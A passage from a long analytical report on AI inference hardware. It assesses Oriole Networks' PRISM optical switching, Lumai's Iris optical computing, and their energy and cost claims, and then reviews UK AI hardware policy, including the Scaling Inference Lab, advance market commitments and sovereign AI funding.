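| 10 nanoseconds | 97% | 99.95% | Over 99.9% |

Commercial switches with moving mirrors take tens of milliseconds to change connections. That is fast enough for moving a cache from a prefill chip to a decode chip, but far too slow for individual tokens.

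### How PRISM sends data

Zervas and colleagues described the system to Gazettabyte, a trade site about optical communications, in May 2025. A transfer has five steps:

1. The sending GPU passes its data to a network card in its server.
2. The card calculates a path and a *time slot* of 100 nanoseconds, or gets them from a controller.
3. When the slot starts, a plug-in module called XTR sets its laser to the right colour and sends the light down the right fibre.
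4. The light passes through a glass router, which directs each colour to a different output, as a prism would. The router has no electronics and uses no power.
5. The XTR module at the receiving server turns the light back into an electrical signal.

The colour and fibre together serve as the address. The fibre determines the rack, the colour determines the machine within it, and a further choice of channel selects a group of racks. In RAMP, 64 colours, 32 racks per group and 32 groups give 65,536 addresses.

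Lasers need time to settle on a new colour. In *SWIFT*, Gerard, Parsonson and colleagues (2020) solved this at UCL by having one laser transmit while another retunes, with fast optical amplifiers acting as shutters. A laser took up to 14.7 nanoseconds to get close to its new colour, but switching between lasers took less than 0.9 nanoseconds.

PRISM may work in a similar way. In 2025, Gazettabyte reported that a laser needs 100 nanoseconds to retune. A year later, it reported that PRISM sends data in 100-nanosecond windows and sets up a new path in 10 nanoseconds. PRISM could switch paths faster than a laser retunes if one laser retuned while another sent data. If the 10 nanoseconds are part of each window, a link that changes path every window can use at most 90% of its capacity.

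#### Scheduling without buffers

The glass router has nowhere to store data, so two messages must not reach the same receiver on the same channel at once. Data still has to queue, but it now waits in the sending machine until its time slot.

Some traffic is predictable. When GPUs combine partial results in tensor parallelism, every machine can determine in advance which data each GPU will send and where. Ottino and colleagues give formulas that each network card can use to calculate its own colours, fibres and slots, so no card has to request a path.

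Other traffic depends on the text, so the machines have to request connections for it. Oriole Networks' white paper *PRISM* (2025) describes controller cards that grant these requests and can update the paths in less than a microsecond. It gives few details, but *PULSE* (Benjamin, Gerard and colleagues, 2020), which describes an earlier UCL design, explains one method. Each machine sends a 19-bit request with the destination and the number of slots it needs. Every 2.3 nanoseconds, a scheduler for 64 machines picks requests that don't conflict and assigns them colours and slots. It has time for nearly 50 rounds in each 120-nanosecond cycle, and requests that still fail wait for a later cycle. In simulations, the network reached up to 93% of its capacity, with an average delay of 0.7 to 1.2 microseconds.

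Regan told Fierce Network that Oriole's equivalent of Broadcom's 250 nanoseconds would be 10 nanoseconds, but when traffic is unpredictable, the sender first has to wait for a slot. If PRISM's scheduler were as fast as the one in PULSE, the whole transfer, including that wait, would take about as long as passing through three uncongested packet switches. PRISM would then be faster mainly when traffic was predictable or the electronic network was congested.

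#### Keeping the machines synchronised

All machines need to agree on when a slot starts. If a sender's clock is 20 nanoseconds fast and the gap between slots is only 10, its data will overlap with the previous sender's. *Nanosecond Precision Time Synchronization for Optical Data Center Networks* (2024) calls nanosecond precision essential even for networks whose paths last microseconds.

The receiver also has to sample each bit at the right moment, which changes with every new sender. *Optical Switching Data Center Networks* (2023) reports that ordinary transceivers need hundreds of nanoseconds to adjust, longer than one of PRISM's slots. A receiver can adjust faster if the system stores the right timing for each sender. Gerard and colleagues cite an experiment in which adjusting took less than 0.625 nanoseconds. But according to the 2023 survey, the method needs extra time at the sender,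 which lengthens the gaps between packets.

In March 2026, Oriole Networks announced that it had solved the problems of switching, synchronisation and control. Gazettabyte reported that PRISM was running in test environments but that Oriole had not disclosed its synchronisation method. CommonAI could test the claim without knowing the method, by counting errors at the start of each slot as the senders change.

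### Measurements, simulations and targets

The best laboratory evidence is for the fast laser source. Most of the other figures come from simulations, estimates or the company.

| Claim | Figure | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to change colour | Under 0.9 nanoseconds | Measured on 21 of 122 colours | Gerard and colleagues |
| Capacity used with changing traffic | Up to 93% | Simulation | Benjamin and colleagues |
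| Energy to move one bit | 8.5–9.5 picojoules, compared with 383–400 for packet switches | Estimate from component data | Ottino and colleagues |
| Time for PRISM to change path | 10 nanoseconds | Company figure | Gazettabyte |
| Power used by the core network | 81% lower | Company comparison for about 32,000 machines | Oriole Networks |
| GPU time lost to communication | Under 1% | Company target | Oriole Networks |

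The RAMP results don't apply directly to PRISM. Ottino and colleagues gave each machine 32 transceivers with a total bandwidth of 12.8 terabits a second, while PRISM's network card handles 800 gigabits, a sixteenth as much. Their energy comparison also assumes that the electronic network must match RAMP's bandwidth, which would take 64 parallel copies of an NVIDIA network and 306 megawatts, compared with 7.1 to 8 megawatts for RAMP. A single copy of the NVIDIA network, which is closer to what companies build, would use less power than RAMP, at 4.8 megawatts, but RAMP could carry 64 times as much data.

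Oriole's 81% saving applies to the core network alone. If the core drew a tenth of a cluster's power, the cluster would save about 8%. In the earlier cost example, that would cut the cost of a million tokens from 94p to about 92p. The saving depends on removing tiers of switches. Oriole told Gazettabyte that PRISM would replace 192 switches in a cluster of 8,000 GPUs and reduce the number of transceivers by 60%. A single rack has no tiers to remove, so a small test in the lab can't confirm the 81%.

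Idle time affects the cost much more. The Next Web reports Oriole's claim that GPUs are idle about 60% of the time in current systems and would be idle less than 1% of the time with PRISM. If they worked 99% of the time instead of 40%, they would produce about 2.5 times as many tokens, which would reduce the 94p in the cost example to 38p. But Oriole also claims a tenfold increase in output, and the remaining factor of four would have to come from another source, such as larger groups of GPUs with bigger batches.

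The 60% may not be typical of inference either. Oriole's white paper says network delays take up to 40–60% of *training* time on about 128 machines, and Ottino and colleagues cite the same range. CommonAI can test this by measuring idle time on the same AMD GPUs, first with an ordinary network and then with PRISM.

### Which inference traffic would gain most

*Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) describes two main kinds of traffic: partial results being combined in tensor parallelism, and tokens being exchanged between experts. The token exchange is harder for a circuit switch to handle because each GPU sends small amounts of data to many others.

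Suppose 64 GPUs share a mixture-of-experts model with 80 layers. Each GPU holds one token from each of 32 users and sends each token to eight experts chosen at random. That makes 256 copies, or about four for each GPU. At 16 kilobytes a copy, sending four takes 1.3 microseconds at 400 gigabits a second. If a GPU sends to the other 63 one after another, this takes 83 microseconds. Each layer needs two such exchanges, one to send the tokens out and one to return the results.

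With a switch that takes 10 milliseconds to change path, the 63 changes would take 0.63 seconds per exchange, and producing one new token for each user would take more than a minute and a half. With a 300-microsecond switch, each token would still take three seconds. At 100 nanoseconds, communication takes 14 milliseconds per token, and path changes account for only one of those. At that speed, faster links help more than faster switching. PRISM's 800-gigabit card would cut the 14 milliseconds to about 7.6, while reducing the path change to 10 nanoseconds would save less than one more millisecond.

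PRISM also has to compete with the fast electronic links inside servers and racks. Ottino and colleagues note that even an NVIDIA A100 server gives each GPU 2.4 terabits a second of internal bandwidth, three times the speed of PRISM's card. Oriole acknowledges in its white paper that electronic switches work well for groups of up to 72 chips. A 64-GPU rack with such links would probably beat PRISM in this example. PRISM should help most when a model's experts are spread over several racks, because electronic links between racks are much slower. If Cluster 3 is a single rack, CommonAI may not be able to show PRISM's main advantage.

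Other traffic would gain less. Each pipeline stage sends small messages, but always to the same neighbour, so a fixed fibre would be enough. Tensor parallelism has a regular pattern that suits PRISM's fixed schedules, but its traffic usually stays within one server.

Software can also hide some network delay by letting the GPUs compute while data is moving. Oriole concedes in its white paper that DeepSeek has done this successfully for expert traffic, but argues that PRISM avoids congestion without such complicated software.

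### Uneven traffic, light loss, software and failures

Expert traffic is hard to schedule because it is uneven and unpredictable. *MoX* (2026) points out that demand changes with every batch and that some experts receive more tokens than others. If half the tokens need one expert, they all have to reach the same GPU, and a faster switch doesn't increase the bandwidth of that GPU's link. The operator can put copies of popular experts on several GPUs, but the scheduler still has to keep up with changes in demand.

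Light loss limits the size of the network. PULSE and the largest version of RAMP use *star couplers*, glass parts that split incoming light equally among their outputs, so with 64 outputs each gets one sixty-fourth of the light. Amplifiers can make up for the loss, but they use power and add noise. PRISM's router wastes much less light because it sends each colour to one output instead of splitting it. In its white paper, Oriole promises a million endpoints with a single hop between any two. That is about 15 times the limit that Ottino and colleagues calculated for RAMP. Oriole's next product, PRISM Ultra, is also meant to connect a million chips, but according to Gazettabyte it would link only thousands directly. Data for the rest would pass through an electronic step in one of the chips.

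AI programs usually send data through communication libraries from NVIDIA or AMD. Oriole is writing plug-ins for these libraries so that customers won't have to rewrite their programs. The plug-ins may not satisfy the largest cloud companies, which use their own protocols. Zervas told Gazettabyte that working with them "becomes a collaboration". An Ethernet gateway would connect PRISM to the rest of a data centre, so a customer could install PRISM in one area first.

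The glass core has no electronics that can fail. The complicated parts are in the XTR modules, each of which includes a tunable laser and a switch. In RAMP, every machine has many transceivers, so losing one reduces its capacity only slightly. In its white paper, Oriole promises backup controllers and two paths through the router. If a machine has only two paths, losing one could halve its capacity, so CommonAI should disconnect modules and controllers during the trial to see how much the system slows down.

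### Slower switches and rival companies

Google already uses optical switches with tiny moving mirrors to connect its AI chips. Morgan (2026), in *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch*, writes that these switches join up to 9,216 chips in one cluster. The mirrors take milliseconds to switch, but this hardly matters because Google sets up the paths for a job and leaves them in place. Coherent sells switches based on liquid crystals, which also take milliseconds.

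Mellette and colleagues built a faster "rotor" switch that changes path in less than 20 microseconds. It rotates through a fixed series of connections regardless of traffic, so it needs no central scheduler. When traffic is uneven, machines relay data for one another, and the network can lose up to half its ideal throughput. That loss is acceptable for large transfers, but waiting several milliseconds for the right connection is too slow for an expert exchange.

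Salience Labs, a spin-out from the universities of Oxford and Münster, has a 32-port switch on a chip and plans versions with 64 and 128 ports. The company hasn't revealed how the switch works. Morgan estimates that the switch changes path in under 300 microseconds, which is much faster than mirrors but thousands of times slower than Oriole's figure for PRISM. Salience's switch works with existing transceivers, according to Converge Digest, while PRISM needs new network cards, modules and controllers. Customers who want to rearrange a cluster between jobs may find Salience's switch fast enough and easier to install.

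Oriole's rivals have also raised more money. Salience Labs (2026) raised $125 million in October from investors that include AMD's venture arm, so AMD is backing one optical company while testing another's network. iPronics raised the same amount a month earlier, according to Optics and Photonics News (2026). Oriole had raised about $35 million by June and was looking for more. It plans to increase production in 2027.

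Packet switches are improving too. Broadcom and NVIDIA now build optical parts into some of theirs, which saves part of the power that separate transceivers use and lets customers keep their existing software. Telecoms companies also once hoped to remove electronics from their networks. IEEE ComSoc notes that optical switches found a market there, but fully optical networks never became mainstream.

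## Computing with light

Cluster 4 will do part of its arithmetic with light, using Iris servers from Lumai, a company spun out of the University of Oxford in 2021. The announcement, published by Photonics Online on 3 November 2026, describes a system of several servers in a commercial data centre and calls it the lab's first optical inference platform. ARIA and Lumai do not appear to have said how many servers there will be or when they will start running. Lumai is a small company that announced funding of just over $10 million in April 2025, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Lumai Lands Funds to Push 3D Optical Computing*.

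### Multiplying with beams

Each layer of a language model takes a list of numbers that represents a token, called a *vector*, and multiplies it by a grid of weights, called a *matrix*. Every output is a sum of inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. With two inputs, 0.8 and 0.4, and four weights, the outputs might be:

- first output: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5
- second output: 0.25 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.6

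An optical multiplier gets the same answers in four steps:

1. Two modulators, which dim light on command, set one beam to 0.8 of full brightness and the other to 0.4.
2. Each beam spreads over two cells of a grid, and each cell passes a fraction of the light equal to its weight. The first beam leaves its cells at 0.4 and 0.2, and the second at 0.1 and 0.4.
3. A lens gathers the light for each output onto one detector, so 0.4 and 0.1 land together, as do 0.2 and 0.4.
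4. The detectors read 0.5 and 0.6.

Spreading a beam over two cells halves the light in each, so the electronics have to scale the readings back up.

A bigger grid does more multiplications in the same time. Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era* gives a maximum of 2,048 by 2,048, or 4.2 million weights. *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (Bagchi, Pietrak and colleagues, 2026), a design study with two co-authors from Lumai, assumes a grid of that size made of tiny mirrors, with 8 billion vectors passing through it each second. Such a grid would do 67,000 trillion operations a second, 67 times as many as the example accelerator. Several colours of light can share one grid, each carrying a different vector, so eight colours would multiply the speed by eight. These figures are design targets for a machine that nobody has built.

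### Negative numbers and noise

About half of a model's weights are negative, but a beam's brightness can't be. If the 0.25 in the first output were −0.25, the answer should be 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. One solution is to collect the positive and negative products on separate detectors and subtract the second reading from the first. The optical accelerators in *Green Light* (2026) use these detector pairs, called balanced photodetectors.

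The other solution, which Bagchi and colleagues use, stores each number in the height of the light wave instead of its brightness. A negative number is a wave with its crests and troughs swapped, so the lens adds 0.4 and −0.1 to get 0.3 directly. But brightness is the square of the height, so an ordinary detector gives the same reading for 0.3 and −0.3, and the receiver needs a way to recover the sign. According to the November announcement, Iris encodes numbers as brightness, which suggests it uses the first method or something like it.

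Noise limits how finely the detectors can read the result. According to *LightMat-HP* (2026), which reports tests on an optical prototype, n bits of precision require 2ⁿ distinguishable readings, so eight bits require 256. Light arrives as photons, and if a detector catches N of them on average, its count varies by about √N from one reading to the next. To keep that variation within one step out of 256, the detector has to catch about 256², or 65,536, photons at full brightness. For four bits, 256 photons are enough. Each extra bit therefore requires four times as much light. Lasers and amplifiers add more noise, and parts drift as they warm up. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) puts the usual limit on precision at four to eight bits.

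Lumai quotes four-bit and eight-bit "equivalent" precision, which may not be the same as four-bit and eight-bit precision on a GPU. The exact sum of 2,048 products of eight-bit numbers can take 27 bits, and a digital chip can keep most or all of those bits until the sum is finished. An eight-bit detector rounds the sum to one of 256 levels. Llama 3 70B's vectors have 8,192 numbers, so a 2,048-wide grid has to process them in four slices, each with its own rounding. Whether this harms the answers depends on the model.

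### The electronics around the optics

Light can't store weights or a KV cache, so both stay in electronic memory. Optical hardware also has no good way to do the steps between multiplications, such as *softmax*, which turns attention scores into proportions. The data therefore has to return to electronic form many times as it passes through the model. Each time, *converters* turn digital numbers into signals for the modulators and turn the detectors' signals back into digital numbers.

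The standard objection to optical computing is the energy that conversion uses. The review *Integrated photonic computing* (2026) finds that converters use up much of the energy that the optics save. A large grid helps because the number of multiplications grows with the square of its width, while the number of conversions grows only with the width. The table uses energy figures from *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025), which come to about 17 picojoules for one eight-bit conversion in each direction at high speed.

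| Grid | Multiplications per conversion | Converter energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 1 | 4,200 femtojoules |
| 64 × 64 | 32 | 130 femtojoules |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 1,024 | 4 femtojoules |

For comparison, NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra draws 1,400 watts for 5,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or 280 femtojoules per operation for the whole chip. A small optical grid would barely be worth building, but a 2,048 by 2,048 grid would be much easier to justify, provided it is kept full and busy.

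Lumai promises 100 trillion operations a second per watt for its later servers, which is 10 femtojoules per operation. The converters alone would use about 40% of that. The figure is ambitious but doesn't contradict the physics. But higher precision would be a problem, because by the same measure each extra bit doubles the energy of a conversion, and at 12 bits the converters would use more than six times the full 10 femtojoules.

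### Why Lumai aims at prefill

Changing the weights takes much longer than changing the inputs. In the design by Bagchi and colleagues, millions of tiny mirrors have to move and settle before the next block of weights is ready. If that took 30 microseconds (an assumed figure), the grid could have processed 240,000 vectors in that time. A single 10,000-token prompt would keep the optics busy for about 4% of the time, even with a second grid loading while the first one works. To raise that share, an operator could combine many prompts or buy enough grids to hold the model permanently. A model with 70 billion weights would need nearly 17,000 grids.

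Decode is far less suited to optical computing than prefill. With 32 users, only 32 vectors pass through before the weights change, and memory is the bottleneck anyway. So Lumai sells Iris for prefill and expects customers to keep GPUs or other silicon chips for decode. Burr (2026), Lumai's head of product, makes the commercial argument in *Prefill Is the Bottleneck Nobody's Solving*, pointing out that chip companies have built special hardware for decode while prefill still runs on general-purpose chips. That fits the mixed systems from NVIDIA and Cerebras, which both leave prefill to GPUs.

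For decode, Lumai's design study proposes storing each token's input to a layer instead of its keys and values, and using light to recompute the keys and values at every step. For older models this halves the data to be read, and in simulation the attention step runs 1.92 to 1.99 times as fast as on an ideal GPU with the same memory bandwidth. The estimated energy saving is 6–24% against GPUs' rated power and 37–43% against their measured consumption. Converters and their amplifiers use 67% of the energy and the laser 2.7%. Newer models share keys and values between parts of a layer, which removes the benefit. For each token, Llama 3 70B stores 2,048 key and value numbers per layer, while the layer's input has 8,192, so the method would quadruple the cache.

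Two features of current models also reduce the benefit for prefill. One is attention. *The Matrix Math That's Breaking Your Inference Stack* (Burr, 2026) puts matrix multiplication at well over 90% of the arithmetic in inference, but that includes attention, where both sets of numbers being multiplied come from the prompt, so neither can stay on the grid from one prompt to the next. The design study leaves attention to digital circuits. If Iris does too, even optics that took no time would speed up the earlier 10,000-token prefill at most twelvefold. At 100,000 tokens, where attention is nearly half of the work, the limit is about twofold. Lumai's chief executive, Xianxin Guo, says the processor is especially effective with long inputs (Nenni, 2026, *CEO Interview with Xianxin Guo of Lumai*), so it matters a great deal which part of the machine handles attention.

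The second is the mixture of experts. If each token uses one thirty-second of the experts, each expert processes only about 300 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt, and the grid spends even more of its time waiting for weights.

### What Iris Nova has run

Lumai (2026) launched Iris Nova in April and called it the first optical system to run language models with billions of parameters in real time. It ran Llama 8B and 70B, both dense models. A digital processor runs the software and controls the system, and what Lumai calls an optical tensor engine does the main multiplications. Customers can get a Nova for evaluation rather than production use.

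Lumai has released one comparative result. *The Next AI Infrastructure Challenge Is Before the First Token* (Lumai, 2026) reports that Nova did about ten times as much computing per watt as "GPU-based equivalents" on prefill. It doesn't name the GPU, define "real time", or give the prompt length, precision or power draw. Tokens per second and answer accuracy would be more informative, but Lumai does not appear to have published either for Nova.

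Nova is also an early design made of separate optical parts. D'Alessandro (2026), writing for Lumai in *Light Over Silicon*, says the next server, Aura, will move towards integrated parts in about two years, followed by a third, Tetra. The target of 100 trillion operations per watt is for Aura and Tetra. The lab will presumably get Novas, since no other Iris server is available.

### How much energy faster prefill can save

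The November announcement claims that Iris could cut data centre power by 90%, and that pairing it with silicon for decode gives "at least 16x better energy efficiency per inference". Both figures depend on how much of the energy goes to prefill in the first place. If prefill's share is p and its energy falls by a factor of k, the new total is

1 − p + p / k.

Even if prefill used no energy, decode would still use as much as before. Total energy could therefore fall by 90% only if prefill had originally used at least 90% of it, and a 16-fold gain would require at least 93.75%.

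The next table estimates the share for several kinds of work on the example accelerator, with the dense 70-billion-parameter model. It assumes equal power in both phases and 32 users sharing the machine, or three in the agent rows because agents' caches are so large. In practice, GPUs draw less power during decode, as *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains, so the true shares for prefill are somewhat higher.

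| Work | Prefill's share of energy | Saving if prefill uses a tenth of the energy |
|---|---|---|
| Read 10,000 tokens, answer in 10 | 99% | 89% |
| Read 10,000 tokens, write 500 | 69% | 62% |
| Read 10,000 tokens, write 2,000 | 36% | 32% |
| Read 1,000 tokens, write 500 | 31% | 28% |
| Typical coding-agent call, cache kept | 11% | 10% |
| Same call, cache lost | 92% | 82% |

With a 10,000-token prompt, the answer must be shorter than about 125 tokens to reach the 90% threshold and shorter than about 75 to reach the 93.75% threshold. Some real services do pair long prompts with very short answers. These could include checking documents for banned content, picking out one date from each of a million contracts, or scoring search results. Guo also mentions recommendation systems and video processing. A chatbot falls far short of both thresholds, and an agent reaches them only when the system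 has discarded its cache, which better storage could prevent at much lower cost.

Published measurements of prefill's share disagree, and batching may be part of the reason. With one user at a time, the 69% in the second row drops to about 14%, because decode reads all the weights for each token of a single answer. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that prefill contributed negligibly to total energy. *The Real Cost of Context* (Krupp and Calatrava-Nicolas, 2026) argues that existing estimates concentrate on output and often understate the energy used by agents' long inputs. It found that part of prefill energy grows with the square of the input length, as the attention arithmetic predicts.

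For the mixture-of-experts version of the model, the 69% falls to roughly 23%, and three-quarters of the remaining prefill is attention. That is a poor outlook for a prefill machine, because many of the leading open models now use a mixture-of-experts design.

The company's figures aren't quite consistent either. If prefill becomes ten times as efficient and nothing else changes, the whole system can become at most ten times as efficient, even on work that is all prefill. The 16-fold claim must therefore depend on a later server, a better decode chip than the one in the comparison, or some other difference. Any gain from a better decode chip would not be due to computing with light.

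### Fifty times the speed at a tenth of the cost

Lumai's home page, *The future of AI acceleration*, describes a "roadmap from 4x to 50x". The 50-fold speed-up is a goal for the product line, and nothing suggests that Nova has reached it.

The goal is at least in the right range for arithmetic alone. Lumai plans a million trillion operations a second within 10 kilowatts. That is 28 times the roughly 35,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second that seven Blackwell Ultra chips provide for about the same power. The same comparison with the older example accelerator gives a ratio of about 70. Lumai doesn't state the precision behind its figure. If it means four-bit operations, the fair comparison is with the GPU's faster four-bit mode.

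Users would notice less. Prefill 50 times as fast would cut the wait for the first token in the 10,000-token example from 1.5 seconds to 0.03. But a 500-token answer at 23 tokens a second would still take 22 seconds to generate, so the whole answer would arrive only 6% sooner. The prompt's KV cache would also take 0.07 seconds to cross a 400-gigabit link to the decode chip, more than twice as long as the prefill.

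The claim of one-tenth the cost of ownership is harder to believe. Electricity was only 28p of the 94p per million tokens in the earlier cost example. To reach 9.4p with 90% less power, the hardware cost would also have to fall from 66p to 6.6p, so a rack at the same price would have to produce ten times as many tokens. The decode chips would also still cost money. If prefill accounts for 69% of a service's total cost, making it free leaves 31%, three times the figure Lumai suggests. Lumai has not published a price for Nova, so outsiders cannot make a better estimate.

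### ARIA's reasons and the remaining objections

David Lewis, ARIA's chief science and technology officer, called Lumai's system "the most mature optical compute platform we evaluated". He also said it could improve energy efficiency and reduce dependence on scarce hardware from global supply chains. The claim about maturity is modest and sounds right, since few optical computers have run a 70-billion-parameter model, but it only compares Lumai's system with other optical machines, and its main competitors are GPUs.

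The supply-chain argument is only partly convincing. Burr says the optical and electronic parts come from the same technology platform that data centres already use for communications. But Iris also needs a digital processor, memory and thousands of fast converters, all of which are silicon. Assembly is also slow. D'Alessandro reports that aligning and attaching an optical fibre can take 100 to 1,000 times as long as making an ordinary chip connection, and the design study has 2,048 input channels for each grid. Makers of optical network equipment have the same problem and are spending heavily to solve it, which should help Lumai.

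Optical parts can't shrink much below the wavelength of light, so they are far larger than transistors, which is another old objection to optical computing. Lumai addresses this by using the space above the chip. Beams that cross in open space don't need a separate channel for each multiplication, while in the usual chip-based designs losses and interference grow with the size of the matrix. The drawback is that the lenses, mirrors and detectors have to stay aligned despite vibration from the many fans in the room.

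Burr replies that Iris works with PyTorch, the most common framework for building AI models, and fits into air-cooled racks. Customers may still have to adapt their models. Lumai's *The Power Of Optical Compute* mentions "hardware-aware quantization", which means rounding a model's numbers to suit the machine. Each new model would need that step and a check of its answers.

The field's history is a reason for caution. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that companies that set out to compute with light have found their most immediate market in communications. It also cites research showing that optical computing saves energy mainly with large models and large batches, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

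### What a rack could settle

CommonAI could answer the main question by running prefill on both Iris servers and current GPUs, using the same decode GPUs with each. Both setups would process the same prompts, and a meter at the wall would measure all the electricity used, including by the digital processors, lasers and fans. Repeating the test with prompts from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens would show whether attention cancels the gain. Adding a mixture-of-experts model would show how long the machine takes to load weights. Lumai would not have to reveal how its optics work for either test.

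The testers should also compare the answers with those of an unmodified model, because small errors can build up over 80 layers. They should keep the rack running for months, because a short demonstration wouldn't reveal whether the optical system needs frequent recalibration or a specialist to realign it. The resulting downtime could cancel out the savings in electricity.

Lewis promised that the lab would test Lumai's potential "openly and independently", which is the clearest public sign so far that the lab will publish a cluster's results even if they are unfavourable to the partner. If Nova used a tenth of a current GPU's energy for prefill, measured at the wall and with equally good answers, that would be important even though a whole service would save a smaller proportion of its energy. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because Lumai could reasonably say that Aura, with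 its integrated parts, will do better.

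## The route from test to purchase in British policy

A start-up earns nothing from a good result in the lab until somebody places an order. Large buyers want to see new hardware working at scale before they commit to it, but a start-up can't afford to build at that scale without orders or investors who expect orders.

Buyers have good reason to be cautious about unproven hardware. Suppose a cloud company needs computing that would cost £100 million with ordinary GPUs, and a start-up offers the same capacity for £70 million. If the new machines don't work, the company has wasted £70 million and still has to spend the £100 million. If they work with probability p, the expected cost of the start-up's offer is 70 + 100(1 − p) million pounds. That is below £100 million only if p is above 70%, so a buyer who puts the chance at 50% will turn down a 30% discount. A trial rack costs far less than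 £70 million, and a good result could raise the buyer's estimate to 80%, enough to justify the purchase. A big cloud company can run such a trial itself, but it has no reason to share the result, so the start-up has to prove its machines again to the next customer.

### Four stages and £1.1 billion

The *UK AI Hardware Plan*, which Keir Starmer's government published on 8 June 2026, describes a path with four stages: develop, demonstrate, deploy and scale. A company first gets help with research and prototypes, then tests its product in realistic conditions, then sells some of it to the state, and finally raises the money to grow. The lab belongs to the second stage.

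| Stage | Main measures | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Grants and prototyping support for hardware companies | Up to £100m |
| Demonstrate | Scaling Inference Lab | At least £20m, on top of ARIA's £50m |
| Deploy | A supercomputer with mixed hardware | £750m, including £400m for specialised chips |
| Scale | A hardware fund run by the American investor Playground Global | Up to £150m |
| Scale | Sovereign AI Fund, which buys shares in young AI companies | £500m |

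The first two rows make up a £120 million innovation budget. The supercomputer will join the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public machines that researchers, small companies and public bodies use for free.

The government says the plan involves over £1.1 billion of public and private investment. The supercomputer, the Playground fund, the innovation budget, £80 million for skills and £18 million for hardware security add up to £1.118 billion, so the government's figure seems to exclude the Sovereign AI Fund. The supercomputer accounts for two-thirds of that sum and the lab's £20 million for less than 2%.

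Ministers want the lab to show new hardware to the largest cloud companies and AI developers. They also want the Sovereign AI Fund to work with the lab to check technologies and prepare them for public computers such as AIRR. But the government does not appear to have said what result would earn a company an investment or an order.

### An order for unfinished chips

Part of the supercomputer money is an *advance market commitment*, a promise to buy a product that is not yet ready, provided it meets set requirements. In the UK government's press release for the plan, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, ministers describe such commitments as binding and say the hardware must outperform the best available.

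The promise mainly raises investors' expected return. Say a start-up needs £50 million to finish a chip that has a 50% chance of working. If it works, there is a 50% chance that customers will buy enough of it to return £150 million to the investors. Their expected return is 0.5 × 0.5 × £150 million, or £37.5 million, which is less than they put in. If a buyer guarantees an order that would return the same £150 million if the chip works, the expected return doubles to £75 million. The investors still carry the risk that the chip won't work, unless the buyer pays for some of the development in advance.

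The British scheme started in November 2025 as a £100 million fund for buying chip technology from UK-based companies, according to TechRepublic's *UK Budget 2025* (2025). The June plan raised it to £150 million, with awards promised for that summer, but the awards came only on 6 December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) announced contracts worth £146.8 million with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. Fractile's chips do arithmetic inside the memory, OLIX is designing a family of chips that each handle a different part of a model's work, and Lumai will supply its optical Iris servers.

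Of the three companies, only Lumai is a technology partner in the lab, and its project there became public only about a month before the award. Fractile had a research grant from ARIA's wider programme, but neither it nor OLIX has one of the first four clusters. At least on the public record, the state ordered the hardware before the lab had reported on any of it, so the first big purchase didn't follow the plan's sequence. This is defensible, because advance commitments exist for unfinished products and waiting for test results would have left the companies less time to deliver.

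DSIT expects the first phase of the supercomputer to go live in early 2028 with the hardware from these contracts. At the earlier estimate of a 1.5-fold improvement a year, commercial hardware will by then be about 1.6 times as cost-effective as it was when the government announced the awards. A chip that only just beats the best one available in December 2026 would be out of date when it arrived. The most important term in the contracts is probably whether the requirements refer to the best hardware at signing or at delivery.

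In its notice, DSIT asks whoever hosts the supercomputer to support the testing of new hardware. The notice doesn't mention the lab, although the lab would be a sensible place to check the machines before delivery. The host, or the leader of a group of hosts, must also be eligible for public research funding and have run national computing services for researchers. Kao Data could therefore probably take part only as a partner, and hardware that works in its building may need to be tested again in another one, with different staff.

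#### The next chance to sell

A further £250 million will buy specialised hardware for the second phase, in the financial year 2029/30. This suits the lab's timetable better, since the first clusters should have produced results well before then. DSIT's list of parts for the supercomputer matches the lab's projects quite closely. It includes specialised inference hardware like Lumai's, advanced networking like Oriole Networks', and software like Callosum's that coordinates different chips. The list has no obvious place for Cluster 1's older GPUs. The remaining £350 million of the £750 million will pay for established suppliers' hardware and for the data centre.

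### What Burnham's government kept

By late July 2026, Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister. According to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026), his government put AI, chip manufacturing and drones into a single industrial strategy linked to national security. It also closed DSIT, the science department that had written the plan, and the enlarged business department took over the lab's government funding. Burnham created an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, according to Coleman and Lawrence's *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*.

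The reorganisation may explain why the chip contracts came months late, but the programmes survived and most of them grew. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund and new investment in chip design in Edinburgh. The fund had bought shares in OLIX that summer, its fifth such investment, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). In November it joined a funding round of more than £500 million that valued Fractile at over £5 billion, as the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) reported. Counting the fund's earlier stake in Callosum, the state now owns shares in one of the lab's partners and in two of the three companies that won chip contracts.

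A separate scheme pays small companies to develop technology for particular public-sector problems. It opened at the end of August with the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, and by December its budget was £180 million. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two contracts on 2 December, which together use less than 3% of that budget. Arondite gets £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap one AI model for another. Doubleword gets £2 million to run open models for the government on British machines. Wraight's *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (2026) reports that a second round was due to open on 7 December.

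Neither winner makes chips, but Doubleword's work matters to companies that do. Doubleword has already tripled efficiency on Isambard-AI, one of the AIRR supercomputers, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. If software can halve that cost on ordinary GPUs, a new chip needs to either work with the same software or offer a much larger saving of its own.

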